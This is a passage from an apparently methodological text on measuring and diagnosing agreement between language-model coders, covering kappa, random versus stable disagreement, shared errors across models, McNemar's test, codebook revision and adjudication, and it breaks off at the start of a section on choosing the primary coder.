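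Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, had a language model code 300 turns from emotional-support conversations for ten functions, such as validation, problem-solving and prompting the person to see a situation differently. For a random 40 of the turns, they compared four sets of labels: the original ones, a blind repeat by the same model, and one set from each of two other models. The six pairwise kappas ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.63. One of those pairs compares the original labels with the repeat, so the first model's agreement with itself was at most 0.75. Part of the gap between the mean of 0.63 and perfect agreement at 1 is therefore present even when a single model repeats the coding, and can't be attributed to differences between models.

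With only 40 turns, each of these kappas has a margin of error of very roughly 0.17, so the order of the pairs means little. The coders agreed more on broad distinctions. When Wang and colleagues merged the ten functions into three families, the mean kappa rose to 0.72.

#### Separating randomness from stable differences

For a yes-or-no code, repeat runs of both coders make it possible to work out how much of their disagreement is random. Suppose that over many runs the first coder would label a particular response "refusal" with probability *a*, and the second with probability *b*. Two runs of the first coder disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of the second with probability 2b(1 − b). One run of each disagrees with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which can be rearranged as

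disagreement between the coders = average of the two coders' disagreement with themselves + (a − b)²

The last term, averaged over all responses, is the disagreement that comes from a stable difference in how the two models apply the codebook. PowerBench's coders disagreed on 5.2% of English responses. If, hypothetically, repeat runs changed 1% of the primary coder's labels and 3% of the second coder's, the random part would be 2%, the average of the two, and the stable part would be the remaining 3.2%. Only the stable part is worth tracing to a rule in the codebook.

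The formula also shows that a coder can agree more with another model than with itself. If a coder labels a doubtful response "refusal" on 60% of runs, two of its runs match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A second coder that always labels the response "refusal" matches the first 60% of the time. Agreement between models can therefore be high even when the primary coder is inconsistent, as long as the other model is more consistent.

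#### Identical requests, different answers

Labels can change between runs even when researchers set the temperature to zero and name the exact model version, though many assume that these steps make labels reproducible. Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested that assumption in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* because their own project depended on it. They wanted a model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, and they set the required reliability before starting. In the first campaign, repeated rankings of the same candidates correlated at 0.40, below the required 0.90. In the second, they sent 100 requests and then sent byte-for-byte identical copies the next day. Agreement was 0.78, below the required 0.99. Every request had gone through, and the recorded metadata had stayed the same throughout.

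Repeats probably disagree because servers process several requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic inside the model, which can change a close decision. Follow-up tests suggest that overnight changes to the model were not the cause, since agreement was 0.805 between repeats on the same day and 0.800 between repeats on different days. Four providers had median agreement between 0.74 and 0.88. In a test on a self-hosted server, software meant to make the model's output reproducible helped only when traffic was light, and heavy traffic raised disagreement 8.4-fold.

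Most coding tasks should be more stable than this. The model in the second campaign had to rank ten candidates, many of them almost tied, and a single swap was enough to change the ranking. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that this was close to a worst case. For a refusal code, the same mechanism would mainly affect borderline responses. But the engineering record gave no sign of the instability, so a team has to measure its coder's consistency rather than infer it from the settings. Repeating a small sample is enough for a rough figure. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, sent the requests again for a random tenth of their material.

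Even a perfect repeat run would show only that the coder is consistent, not that its labels are right.

### Comparing models with people

Low agreement between two models may mean that one of them codes poorly, or that the code is hard for anyone to apply. Measuring agreement between people on the same code helps to distinguish these two explanations.

In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers and two model coders, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, score language models' answers to riddles from dozens of cultures. On 4,018 answers that two speakers had labelled, the speakers agreed on which answers were correct with a kappa of 0.80, and each model agreed with each speaker at 0.79 to 0.81. Agreement was much lower when the coders also had to choose among 13 response types, such as "hallucinated" or "right category, wrong entity". Even with partial credit,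 the speakers' kappa was only 0.41, and the models' agreement with people was between 0.38 and 0.52. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the speakers' disagreement to guidelines that left room for interpretation, a problem that replacing the model coders would not have solved.

Nakamura and colleagues found the same relationship across their 14 codes, which 13 language models also applied. On the seven codes where people agreed better, the average human alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 with people. On the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. An alpha of 0.44 would be disappointing for a code in the first group and about as good as anyone could expect in the second, though still a poor basis for a finding. People had an alpha of −0.02 on one code, emotive rhetoric, and a model that agrees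 with people on such a code is matching little more than noise.

Equal kappas do not establish that models and people make the same judgements. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what models do when a user disputes their answer, and one of its codes sorts what happens to the model's original claim into four outcomes. On this code, the model coder, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.52, and two people agreed at 0.54. The paper infers that the difficulty lies largely in the code itself. Yet on the responses where the two people agreed, which should have been the easy ones, the model chose their label only 44.9% of the time. When the four outcomes were reduced to keeping or dropping the claim, the match rose to 85.2%, in line with the 84–96% on the study's other codes. The model could evidently tell whether a claim had been kept, but it made the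 finer distinctions differently from the people. Researchers with two human coders should therefore check how often the model matches them on the responses where they agree.

The comparison also depends on whether the reference is one person or several. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support. Their kappa for how far a reply endorsed the person's view was 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the experts' average at 0.65. The paper warns against concluding that the model outperformed the experts, because an average is steadier than either person's ratings. (PowerBench's primary coder had a similar advantage when it was compared with the majority of three people.)

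Averaging may not explain the whole gap. If kappa behaves here like a correlation and the experts' errors are independent, a third expert as good as the other two would agree with their average at a kappa of about 0.40 / √0.70 = 0.48. The rest of the gap could easily be sampling error, because the experts' kappa has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Sixty double-coded replies are too few to measure the experts' agreement precisely enough to tell a good model from an average one.

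### Disagreement sets a minimum on error

Both yardsticks compare one agreement figure with another, so neither measures how many labels are wrong. For a yes-or-no code, the relation between agreement and error is simple if the codebook determines the right label.

Two coders disagree on a response exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If both are wrong they agree, because there is only one wrong label to choose. Take the first coder's error rate and remove the shared errors, meaning the responses that both label wrongly. What remains are the responses on which only the first coder is wrong. Doing the same for the second coder and adding the two gives

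disagreement = first coder's error rate + second coder's error rate − 2 × rate of shared errors

When two coders disagree on a response, at least one of them is wrong, unless the codebook leaves that case open. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least the disagreement rate. The coders disagreed on 5.2% of PowerBench's English responses, so their error rates average at least 2.6% if the codebook settles every case. This minimum does not show how the errors are split between the coders, since one could be perfect and the other wrong on 5.2% of responses.

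The level of agreement sets no useful maximum on the number of errors. The coders agreed on 94.8% of the responses, but in principle both could be wrong on any number of those. The table shows how agreement and kappa change with the overlap between two coders' errors when each coder is wrong on 20 of 100 responses. The kappa values are for coders who each label half the responses "yes".

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
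|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60% | 0.20 | 0% |
| 4 (independent errors) | 32 | 68% | 0.36 | 6% |
| 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 13% |
| 15 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 17% |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

Both coders have the same error rate in every row. When their errors are independent, they disagree on 32 responses, and most researchers would go back to the codebook. When they share 15 errors, they disagree on only 10 responses and reach Krippendorff's standard of 0.80, so most researchers would publish. As agreement rises across the rows, a larger share of the labels on which the coders agree is wrong.

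With more than two codes, both coders may mislabel a response but choose different codes, so some disagreements are responses that both got wrong. The number of disagreements still sets a minimum on the coders' total errors, but no maximum.

Human labels can provide an upper bound on the coders' error rates. If people check a random 100 of the English responses on which PowerBench's coders agreed and find no errors, the rule of thumb for zero events implies that up to about 3% of the agreed labels could be wrong, which is 2.8% of all responses. Because the coders disagreed on 5.2% of responses, their two error rates would add up to at most 5.2 + 2 × 2.8 = 10.8%, or 5.4% on average. For a rare code, people should check the agreed "yes" and agreed "no" labels separately, because a random 100 would contain few agreed "yes" labels.

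### How often models share errors

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so we might expect their errors to overlap somewhat. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overlap for nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

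Kohli calculated the correlation between each two models' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they fall on exactly the same items. The average was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent voters:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models thus provided about as much information as two independent ones, and their majority vote was about as accurate as the best single model (72.0% versus 71.8%). All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models all gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 9% of them.

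Some of this could reflect hard items rather than a weakness peculiar to models. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those people disagreed about most, where the "correct" label may have won by only a few votes. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. The models also shared a tendency to choose "contradiction" wrongly. This error accounted for 51% of the confusions on the pairs that all nine got wrong, though "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of the sample.

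Kohli's average error correlation of 0.39 suggests how far agreement might mislead in practice. If two coders are each wrong on 20% of responses and their errors correlate at that level, they share errors on about 10% and disagree on about 20%, as in the middle row of the table above. The row with 15 shared errors would need a correlation of 0.69, which is higher than for any pair of Kohli's models. For PowerBench's English responses, disagreement of 5.2% would mean that each coder is wrong on 2.7% if their errors are independent, 4.5% at Kohli's average correlation and 7% at the highest one observed (0.60). These figures assume that both coders are wrong equally often and that a correlation from one task carries over to another. Neither assumption is safe, but the estimates are more informative than assuming independence by default.

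A model with a different design can still make the same errors as ordinary language models. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three ordinary language models with Jev, a commercial classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On all seven datasets with ordered ratings, the four models agreed with one another more than with people. On essays by language learners, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 among the models and 0.18 between models and human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

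Part of this shared error may come from a difference in instructions. The models read rubrics written by Rao and Callison-Burch, while the human raters had followed each dataset's original guidelines. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did, as would happen if the human raters shared an unwritten convention of marking generously. In that case, the models applied their rubrics consistently but were held to a different standard. The gap is a problem for a study that wants to match the human ratings, whatever its cause.

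*CulturalRiddles* offers cleaner evidence because the coders had the same information as the people. The two models matched people about as well as people matched each other, yet they shared roughly two thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25–29% of answers that were valid but differed from the reference answer, compared with about 5% of those that speakers had simply marked correct. Both also wrongly accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, more than for other models. This last pattern would be the most harmful in a study of values, because if both coders are too lenient towards the same studied model, the comparison between models is biased and the second coder's results appear to support it.

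#### The legal study

The strongest example of this danger seems to come from *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), in which three law students and three language models rated GPT-5.4's analyses of human rights cases. For ratings from 1 to 5 of how comprehensively the analysis covered each legal step, alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. The models' ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent with a pattern of their own and not with human judgement.

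They also explain that the students' alpha is low because nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but there was little variation for alpha to credit. This explanation weakens the conclusion about the models. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

and even a flawless judge would correlate with that average at no more than about √0.23 = 0.48. Against that ceiling, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is not. The calculation treats alpha and the correlations as if they were on the same scale, so it is approximate. But the study can't separate a shared bias among the models from a human reference too coarse to check them against. It does establish that an alpha of 0.41 between models, more than four times the human figure, is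 no proof that they are the better coders.

### Why agreement is still informative

Disagreement between models provides a good deal of information about which labels are doubtful, because models do not share all their errors.

In *CulturalRiddles*, the native speakers disagreed on 27% of the answers that the two models coded differently, and on about 3% of the others. Nakamura and colleagues measured how often models disagreed on texts that people had or hadn't labelled alike. For the codes where people agreed better, a random pair of the 13 models would disagree on about 8% of the texts that all three people had labelled alike, and on about 27% of the texts they had labelled differently. The difference was nearly the same for the less reliable codes. Small changes to a prompt also changed most models' labels more often on the texts that people had labelled differently.

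Those studies measure whether people disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models' labels with labels that experts had settled on together. Six models coded remarks from tutoring sessions, and their accuracy fell as they disagreed more. He and colleagues chose models from several providers to get more varied labels, because in a preliminary test agreement had depended more on the underlying model than on the kind of expert it was told to act as.

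The pattern also holds across whole tasks. Yang (2025) summarises a project in which 15 models relabelled the data of 14 published political science papers. The models agreed little with the original labels and only moderately with each other, but on tasks where they agreed more with each other, they also agreed more with the original coders. A team choosing between two versions of a codebook, or deciding which of 30 values it can code reliably, could use agreement between models as a guide before it has any human labels.

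In Kohli's data, the nine models' majority was right on 91% of the pairs on which all nine agreed and on about 63% of the rest, a figure calculated from the published totals. Unanimity was a strong sign that a label was correct, but a much weaker one than if the models had voted independently, since nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

These results make sense together if models have difficulty with the same things as people but also have habits that people lack. Vague rules and ambiguous texts divide both people and models, so disagreement between models is a good guide to which responses are harder. But when a text triggers a habit that the models share, such as marking contradictions that aren't there or accepting a fluent wrong answer, they agree on the wrong label and the response looks easy. Researchers can therefore use agreement to rank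 responses or codes by difficulty within a study, but they can't know the error rate among the agreed labels until people check some of them.

### When models agree less than people

The ethnographic study by Goodall and colleagues seems to contradict this. Seven models read 567 descriptions of rituals and marked whether the participants sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in synchrony. Two people had coded the same features. The average kappa was 0.57 between the people but only 0.23 between models, so the models did not share a common interpretation of the features, whether the people's or a different one.

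The mixture of models explains much of the difference. The two smallest had three and four billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the largest model's size, and the three-billion one, Llama 3.2, marked features as present in nearly every text. A coder that almost always gives the same answer has a kappa near zero with everyone. Seven models form 21 pairs, and 11 of those include at least one of the two smallest. If those 11 pairs had an average kappa of zero, the other ten would need to average 0.48 to produce the published average of 0.23, and 0.48 is not far below the kappa between people. The real gap between the two groups of pairs is probably smaller, because the larger models also marked absent features as present more often than people did, each to a different degree.

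Task difficulty mattered here too, as the models did better on features where people agreed more (a correlation of 0.61 across the six features). But difficulty did not fully explain the models' performance. People agreed almost perfectly on synchronous singing, with a kappa of 0.92, yet even the best model reached an F1 of only 0.75. An average over models of very different ability therefore reflects both the difficulty of the text and the weakness of particular coders.

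Nakamura and colleagues were able to distinguish these two causes when they rewrote one vague codebook, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, apparently because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. A team that had paired one of these models with a stronger one might have seen agreement fall and wrongly concluded that the new codebook was worse. Nakamura and colleagues recommend dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, and only then treating disagreement among the remaining models as a sign of ambiguity.

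## Finding where and why the coders disagree

The two coders disagreed on 151 of PowerBench's 2,880 English responses. The only way to find out why is to read those responses, and one person could read all 151 in an afternoon. A few calculations beforehand help that person know what to look for, and in a study with thousands of disagreements they help decide which ones to read.

### Which way the disagreements go

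The primary coder alone chose "refusal" in 133 of the 151 disagreements, and the second coder alone in 18. If neither coder were stricter, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the split would be close to 75 and 76. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far a split is from even:

(133 − 18)² / (133 + 18) = 13,225 / 151 = 87.6

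Equally strict coders would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain 87.6. The formula leaves out the 2,729 agreements because they don't show which coder is stricter. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, it is safer to calculate the probability directly, as for coin flips. If the coders were equally strict, five disagreements would all go the same way with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, so five are never enough to show a difference at the 5% level.

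The test assumes that the disagreements are independent. In the worst case, where a disagreement on one answer to a PowerBench request always comes with the same disagreement on the other four, the statistic would shrink to about 17.5, still far above 3.84. The test also requires a sample that was not selected using one coder's labels. All 31 disagreements in Cha and Kim's Moltbook sample were posts that only the primary coder had marked, but half of the sample was chosen from posts that coder had marked, so the split is weak evidence of which coder is stricter overall.

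A difference in strictness also limits how high kappa can go. The primary coder labelled 461 responses as refusals and the second coder 346. Even if all 346 were among the 461, the coders would still disagree on 115 responses. The best possible raw agreement is therefore (346 + 2,419) / 2,880 = 0.960, and

maximum kappa = (0.960 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) = 0.83

The coders reached a kappa of 0.78. The difference in their rates accounts for 115 of the 151 disagreements, and the other 36 cancel out, with 18 in each direction. Some researchers divide kappa by the maximum possible given the coders' rates, which here would give 0.94. This figure helps diagnose disagreement, but it doesn't measure reliability because it ignores the gap between those rates.

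### A stricter coder or a different reading

Coders differ in *threshold* if they would rank the responses in the same order, from clearest help to clearest refusal, but start counting them as refusals at different points. They differ in *meaning* if they would rank the responses differently because they understand the code differently. Worked examples of borderline responses can fix a difference in threshold, but a difference in meaning requires a better definition of the code.

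If two coders differ only in threshold, all their disagreements go the same way, apart from random errors, and kappa stays close to its maximum. If they interpret the code differently, their disagreements often go both ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They had three models judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how those models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The approximate counts below follow from these rates and the published agreement between each pair.

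| Coders | Only the first says yes | Only the second says yes | McNemar's statistic | Kappa | Maximum kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerBench: primary, second | 133 | 18 | 88 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Model Spec: Claude, o3 | 1,127 | 497 | 244 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Model Spec: Claude, Gemini | 980 | 400 | 244 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Model Spec: o3, Gemini | 554 | 604 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share of responses but disagreed on 1,158 of them, with a nearly even split. Anyone who compared only their rates would think that they were interchangeable. Repeat runs would show how much of this is randomness, but a difference in strictness explains almost none of it. Claude was stricter on average, yet o3 still flagged 497 responses that Claude passed. Zhang and colleagues also found each judge lenient in some contexts and harsh in others.

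PowerBench's figures suggest a difference in threshold but don't prove one, because most disagreements would also go one way if only one coder applied a particular rule. For example, a model might give the user who wants to become the sole officer deciding an archive's licensing terms a detailed plan for winning a seat on an elected licensing committee. One coder could call this a refusal because the model substituted another goal, while the other could call it help because a committee seat would give the user some of the influence they want.

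To separate the two explanations, both coders can rate the disputed responses from 0 (no help) to 10 (full help). If the lenient coder gives the committee plan a 4 or 5, the coders probably differ in threshold. If it gives the plan a 9, it isn't counting the substitution against the plan, and a slightly different threshold won't resolve the disagreement.

### Narrowing down the disagreements

The next step is to compare disagreements across languages, studied models and types of request. For PowerBench, the published rates imply that in each of the eight languages, 82% to 88% of the disagreements are outputs that only the primary coder coded as refusals. The second coder finds 75% to 80% as many refusals as the primary coder in every language. A model that coded Swahili or Hindi poorly would probably have produced a different pattern in those languages, so the cause seems to be the codebook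 or the coders' general tendencies.

The type of request matters more. Martorell and colleagues report that most of the difference in English comes from power grabbing, perhaps because a model that avoids helping a user take somebody's power can easily suggest another route to influence. The difference also varies by studied model. For deepseek-v4-pro, the primary coder found only about ten more refusals than the second coder, compared with an average of 26 for the other four models. Deepseek-v4-pro may redirect users less often. But the primary coder comes from the same developer and may also have been more lenient towards it, which can't be ruled out from the counts alone.

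#### Studies with many codes

In a study with many codes, the separate kappas show where to look first. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested how 60 models respond when a user keeps insisting, for example on a doctor's note for a sick day the user did not take. Six model coders from three companies recorded whether each studied model held its position or gave in, and marked which of 17 codes described how it did so. A code counted if at least three coders marked it. Three people also coded 50 of the transcripts.

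For "folded and conceded", each person's kappa with the model consensus was 0.90 or 0.91. For "held and explained", the three kappas were between 0.12 and 0.17. For "held and warned", one person had a kappa of 0.80 while the other two had 0.34 and 0.38, so the people must have read that code differently from one another.

A model that could predict which codes coders will disagree on would save work. Parikh gave the codebook and five transcripts to three models that had not coded anything, and asked them to rank the codes by how often two independent readers would agree. Their combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the observed agreement, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 17 codes. The observed agreement was also unstable, since the three people's patterns of agreement across the codes correlated at 0.29 to 0.65. The test therefore doesn't prove that such forecasts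 are impossible, but they should not replace a measured kappa.

Breaking disagreements down by group can mislead when the groups are small. The model consensus marked "held and cited itself" on four of Google's 11 transcripts, while the three human coders marked it on two, two and none. The model coders could be biased in how they read Google's models, or the difference could be chance, since it may rest on only two transcripts. Parikh finds no sign of coder errors specific to one company, but acknowledges that 50 transcripts can rule out only a large bias.

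#### Pairs of codes

When coders must choose one code from several, a table with one coder's labels in the rows and the other's in the columns shows which codes they confuse. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) uses such a table to compare a model's labels with human reference labels, but it works equally well for two models. The paper's first codebook divides news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types of event. Of the reports with the reference label "other", Llama 3.3 70B labeled only 42% as "other" and 30% as assassinations.

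Tai and Li treated a code as a problem only when they had statistical support. For example, they singled out the code with the lowest F1 only if its gap from the next-lowest was larger than sampling error could explain. They did not need much data to find the problem code, "other", which had the lowest F1 in 96% of 200 repeated draws of 20 reports per code.

### Reading the cases

For each pattern, Tai and Li read five documents alongside the relevant codebook entries, or up to ten if the cause was still unclear. They revised an entry only if the same faulty clause was responsible in most of the cases. With two model coders and no reference labels, most disagreements have one of four causes.

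| Cause | What the disputed responses have in common | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or contradictory rule | They turn on the same clause, and both readings of it are defensible | Rewrite the clause and test it |
| Missing context | The right label depends on something the coders cannot see | Add the context for both coders, unless it reveals the condition under study |
| Response on a boundary | The rule is clear, but the response falls almost on the line | Add a tie-break rule, or report the result under both labels |
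| Coder's mistake | The codebook clearly supports one of the two labels | Keep the codebook, and change the coder's instructions, settings or model |

The Pakistan codebook contradicted itself on assassination. Its definition required that someone deliberately targeted the victim, but a later note applied the label whenever a body was found with bullet wounds. In Tai and Li's other codebook, which covered statements about European summits, one clause classed any sentence saying that Europe "must" or "should" act as purely descriptive, but another allowed statements about the future to count as claiming credit.

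PowerBench's refusal rules all depend on whether the help is "significant", which the codebook doesn't define. The primary coder also applied the redirection rule more widely than the second coder did, but Martorell and colleagues don't report how many of the 133 one-sided disagreements this difference explains. These would be worth counting. If the difference explained 100 of them, and a clearer rule led the second coder to adopt the primary coder's reading, kappa would rise from 0.78 to 0.93, but if it explained only 20, most of the disagreements would remain.

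Missing context is harder to fix when the study varies that context. In PowerBench's nationality arrangements, the user's country appears only in the studied model's system prompt, which the coders do not see. A response that depends on the user's citizenship could therefore be hard for them to label. But showing them the country could bias their labels in the comparison the study makes, so it seems better to accept a few extra disagreements.

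Boundary cases remain even after careful work on the codebook, but researchers can be too quick to blame them for disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a team that refined its guidelines on about 50 pilot samples before five people labelled each item. The paper infers that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement, since all five people gave different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because a rule with two plausible readings would split five people three to two, not five ways.

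Coders can make mistakes for unexpected reasons. In an early run of Parikh's study, the model coders avoided codes whose notes mentioned low agreement, so Parikh removed the notes and reliability figures from the models' version of the codebook. One human coder never used "held and cited itself", which suggests a gap in that person's training more than a fault in the code's definition.

#### When the standard itself is ambiguous

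Sometimes making a rule clearer requires a decision that the people who wrote the codebook never made. Tai and Li treat these cases separately because settling them changes what the study measures.

Zhang and colleagues found many disagreements over whether responses complied with the Model Spec. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements, but Claude flagged it as unreliable because it left out two well-established theories. In another, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal as reasonable pushback, while Claude considered it a breach because users are allowed to have their own material transformed. The researchers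 checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights.

A research team that owns its codebook can decide whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. But researchers who measure compliance with OpenAI's document can't rewrite it. They should report that the non-compliance rate is 35.5% with one judge and 48.1% with another, and identify the passages responsible for the difference. A majority vote would produce a single figure but hide the ambiguity.

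### Testing a revised codebook on fresh responses

A revised codebook needs to be tested on new responses, which is why Hua did not count a second round on the same cases as validation. Tai and Li show how much reusing the old responses can exaggerate the improvement. They revised their codebook using 573 reports about Pakistan, then tested the revisions on 1,045 others.

| Code | F1 on the reports used for diagnosis | F1 on fresh reports |
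|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.40 to 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.54 |
| Riot | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Assassination | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.75 to 0.78 |

The gains on fresh reports were roughly half to two thirds as large as those on the original reports, and the gain for assassination could have been due to chance. The improvement was real, but a team that tested only on the original reports would have overstated it considerably.

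Both coders need to take part in the test, because wording that helps one model apply a rule can make another apply it less accurately. A revision to the European codebook based on errors by one model, Gemma, raised Gemma's F1 for "credit-sharing" by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

People also need to settle the disputed cases before anyone rewrites the rules. He et al. started with an early codebook of tutoring moves, under which a panel of six models matched expert labels 53.4% of the time. When a language model rewrote the codebook from the models' disagreements alone, accuracy on 4,032 separate remarks was 53.1%. Having experts edit the model's proposals made little difference. Accuracy rose to 64.9% when two experts labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained their reasons, and the model revised the codebook from those explanations. This took each expert about three hours, but they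 had already worked on the project for six months, so newcomers might do less well. The result makes sense because disagreement shows that a boundary is unclear, but not where the researchers want it to be.

Higher agreement between models is therefore not enough to justify revising the codebook. Parikh revised the codebook once, using the model coders' disagreements, and froze it before producing any results. Parikh also tried a further revision but rejected it because it raised agreement among the models but not their agreement with any of the people who had coded independently. After a revision is accepted, both coders have to relabel every response they coded under the old rules.

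### Agreement after adjudication

*Adjudication* means that someone assigns a final label to each item the coders disagree on. It often gives better labels, but agreement calculated afterwards no longer measures how well the coders agree. If a researcher ruled on all 151 PowerBench disagreements and changed both coders' labels to match, kappa would be 1.00 even if the rulings were poor. Doing this for half of them would raise raw agreement from 94.8% to 97.4% without improving either coder.

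In Parikh's study, the three people had an alpha of 0.46 on the 17 codes before adjudication, and the six models had 0.66 on the same transcripts. Parikh, who was one of the three, then reviewed all three people's labels where they differed from the models', and accepted 113 additional marks and ruled out 73. Alpha among the people rose to 0.79, which Parikh says largely reflects one person's consistency in making the rulings.

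Comparing the models with the adjudicated labels also favours the models, because people corrected those labels with the models' suggestions in view. Of the 113 accepted marks, 112 had already been proposed by at least three of the six models. Parikh's adjudicated labels match the model consensus at 0.83, but this is not an independent test of the models.

One check suggests that adjudication improved the labels. Parikh adjudicated their own labels before one of the student coders began, and that student never saw the models' marks. On the code for naming the user's feelings, kappa with the student was 0.33 for Parikh's original labels and 0.83 for the adjudicated ones. On the code for warning, it rose from 0.26 to 0.80. The models' marks had apparently led Parikh to real examples that Parikh had missed. The final labels may well be better than anyone's first attempt, but 0.46 is the better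 guide to how closely three people with the same training would agree on another 50 transcripts.

Repeated discussion between coders has a similar effect. Tai and Li note that the European codebook's author reported an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and refinement, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders evidently relied on some rules that the codebook didn't state. Model coders have only the written codebook, so a study should report agreement from before any discussion or adjudication and use the adjudicated labels for its findings.

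### Errors that never reach adjudication

Adjudicating every disagreement still leaves the errors that both coders share, because nobody looks at them. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, used this procedure in a study of coercive control. A woman asks a model to write a letter apologising to her partner for refusing to let him track her phone. Seven models answered versions of this request in nine languages, giving 3,528 responses. Two model coders, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, placed each response in one of four categories:

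- no letter that gives in to him;
- a softened letter, which agrees to the tracking but presents it as her free choice and admits no fault;
- a letter that gives in or blames her, in a reply that also contains something protective;
- the same kind of letter with nothing protective.

Members of the team recoded every item on which the two models differed. Then two groups of native speakers with experience in gender-based violence coded 542 of the replies without seeing the existing labels, and reached a consensus. For 64 replies labeled "softened letter", the consensus was that the letter gave in or blamed her. Another 12 replies had been labeled as holding firm but contained a letter that gave in.

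Since people had already recoded the disagreements, each of these 76 errors was either a label on which both models agreed or a mistake in the recoding. Chang and colleagues don't say how many there were of each, but most seem more likely to be errors the models shared. Under the codebook, a small concession such as "I was inconsiderate" is enough to make a letter self-blaming, and both models could easily miss it.

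These errors are hard to detect from the overall agreement figure. Quadratic weighted kappa between the existing labels and the consensus was 0.91, partly because the two confused categories are adjacent and partly because 146 of the 542 responses came from two models that never wrote the letter, so those responses were easy to code. The errors also affected the code for countering the woman's self-blame, where kappa was only 0.65. Under the codebook, a softened letter never endorses that blame, so a mislabelled letter can also be wrongly credited with countering it.

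The labelling errors affect some findings more than others. The share of replies that held firm changes little, from 59.8% under the existing labels to 57.6% under the consensus. The study's comparison of softened and unsoftened letters is less reliable. It reports mostly softened letters in Spanish, Catalan and French, and mostly unsoftened ones in Hindi and Chinese. Languages with more letters labelled "softened" have more labels that could be wrong in this way, so the true gap between languages is probably smaller than the published one. Agreement on the four categories was also lowest in French, at 0.77, and highest in Arabic and Hindi, at 0.97.

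Researchers therefore need to read some agreed labels as well as the disputed ones. Nakamura and colleagues recommend coding a small random sample by hand before using disagreement between models to choose further cases, because the sample may reveal errors that the models share. After that, the best place to look is among the agreed labels on either side of a boundary between two codes where the coders often disagree, since responses similar to the disputed ones are likely to mislead both coders. In the coercive-control study, that would have meant rereading the replies that both models had labelled "softened letter".

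## Choosing the primary coder

Kappa is the same whichever coder is primary, so it can't show which one codes better. PowerBench's two coders would also have a kappa of 0.78 if gpt-5.4-nano had been the primary coder and deepseek-v4-flash-0731 the second. The choice still matters, because the English refusal rate is 16.0% under one coder and 12.0% under the other. Only people can determine which coder is more accurate, but they need to label far fewer responses than one might expect.

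### Labelling only the disagreements

For a yes-or-no code, each coder's accuracy has two parts:

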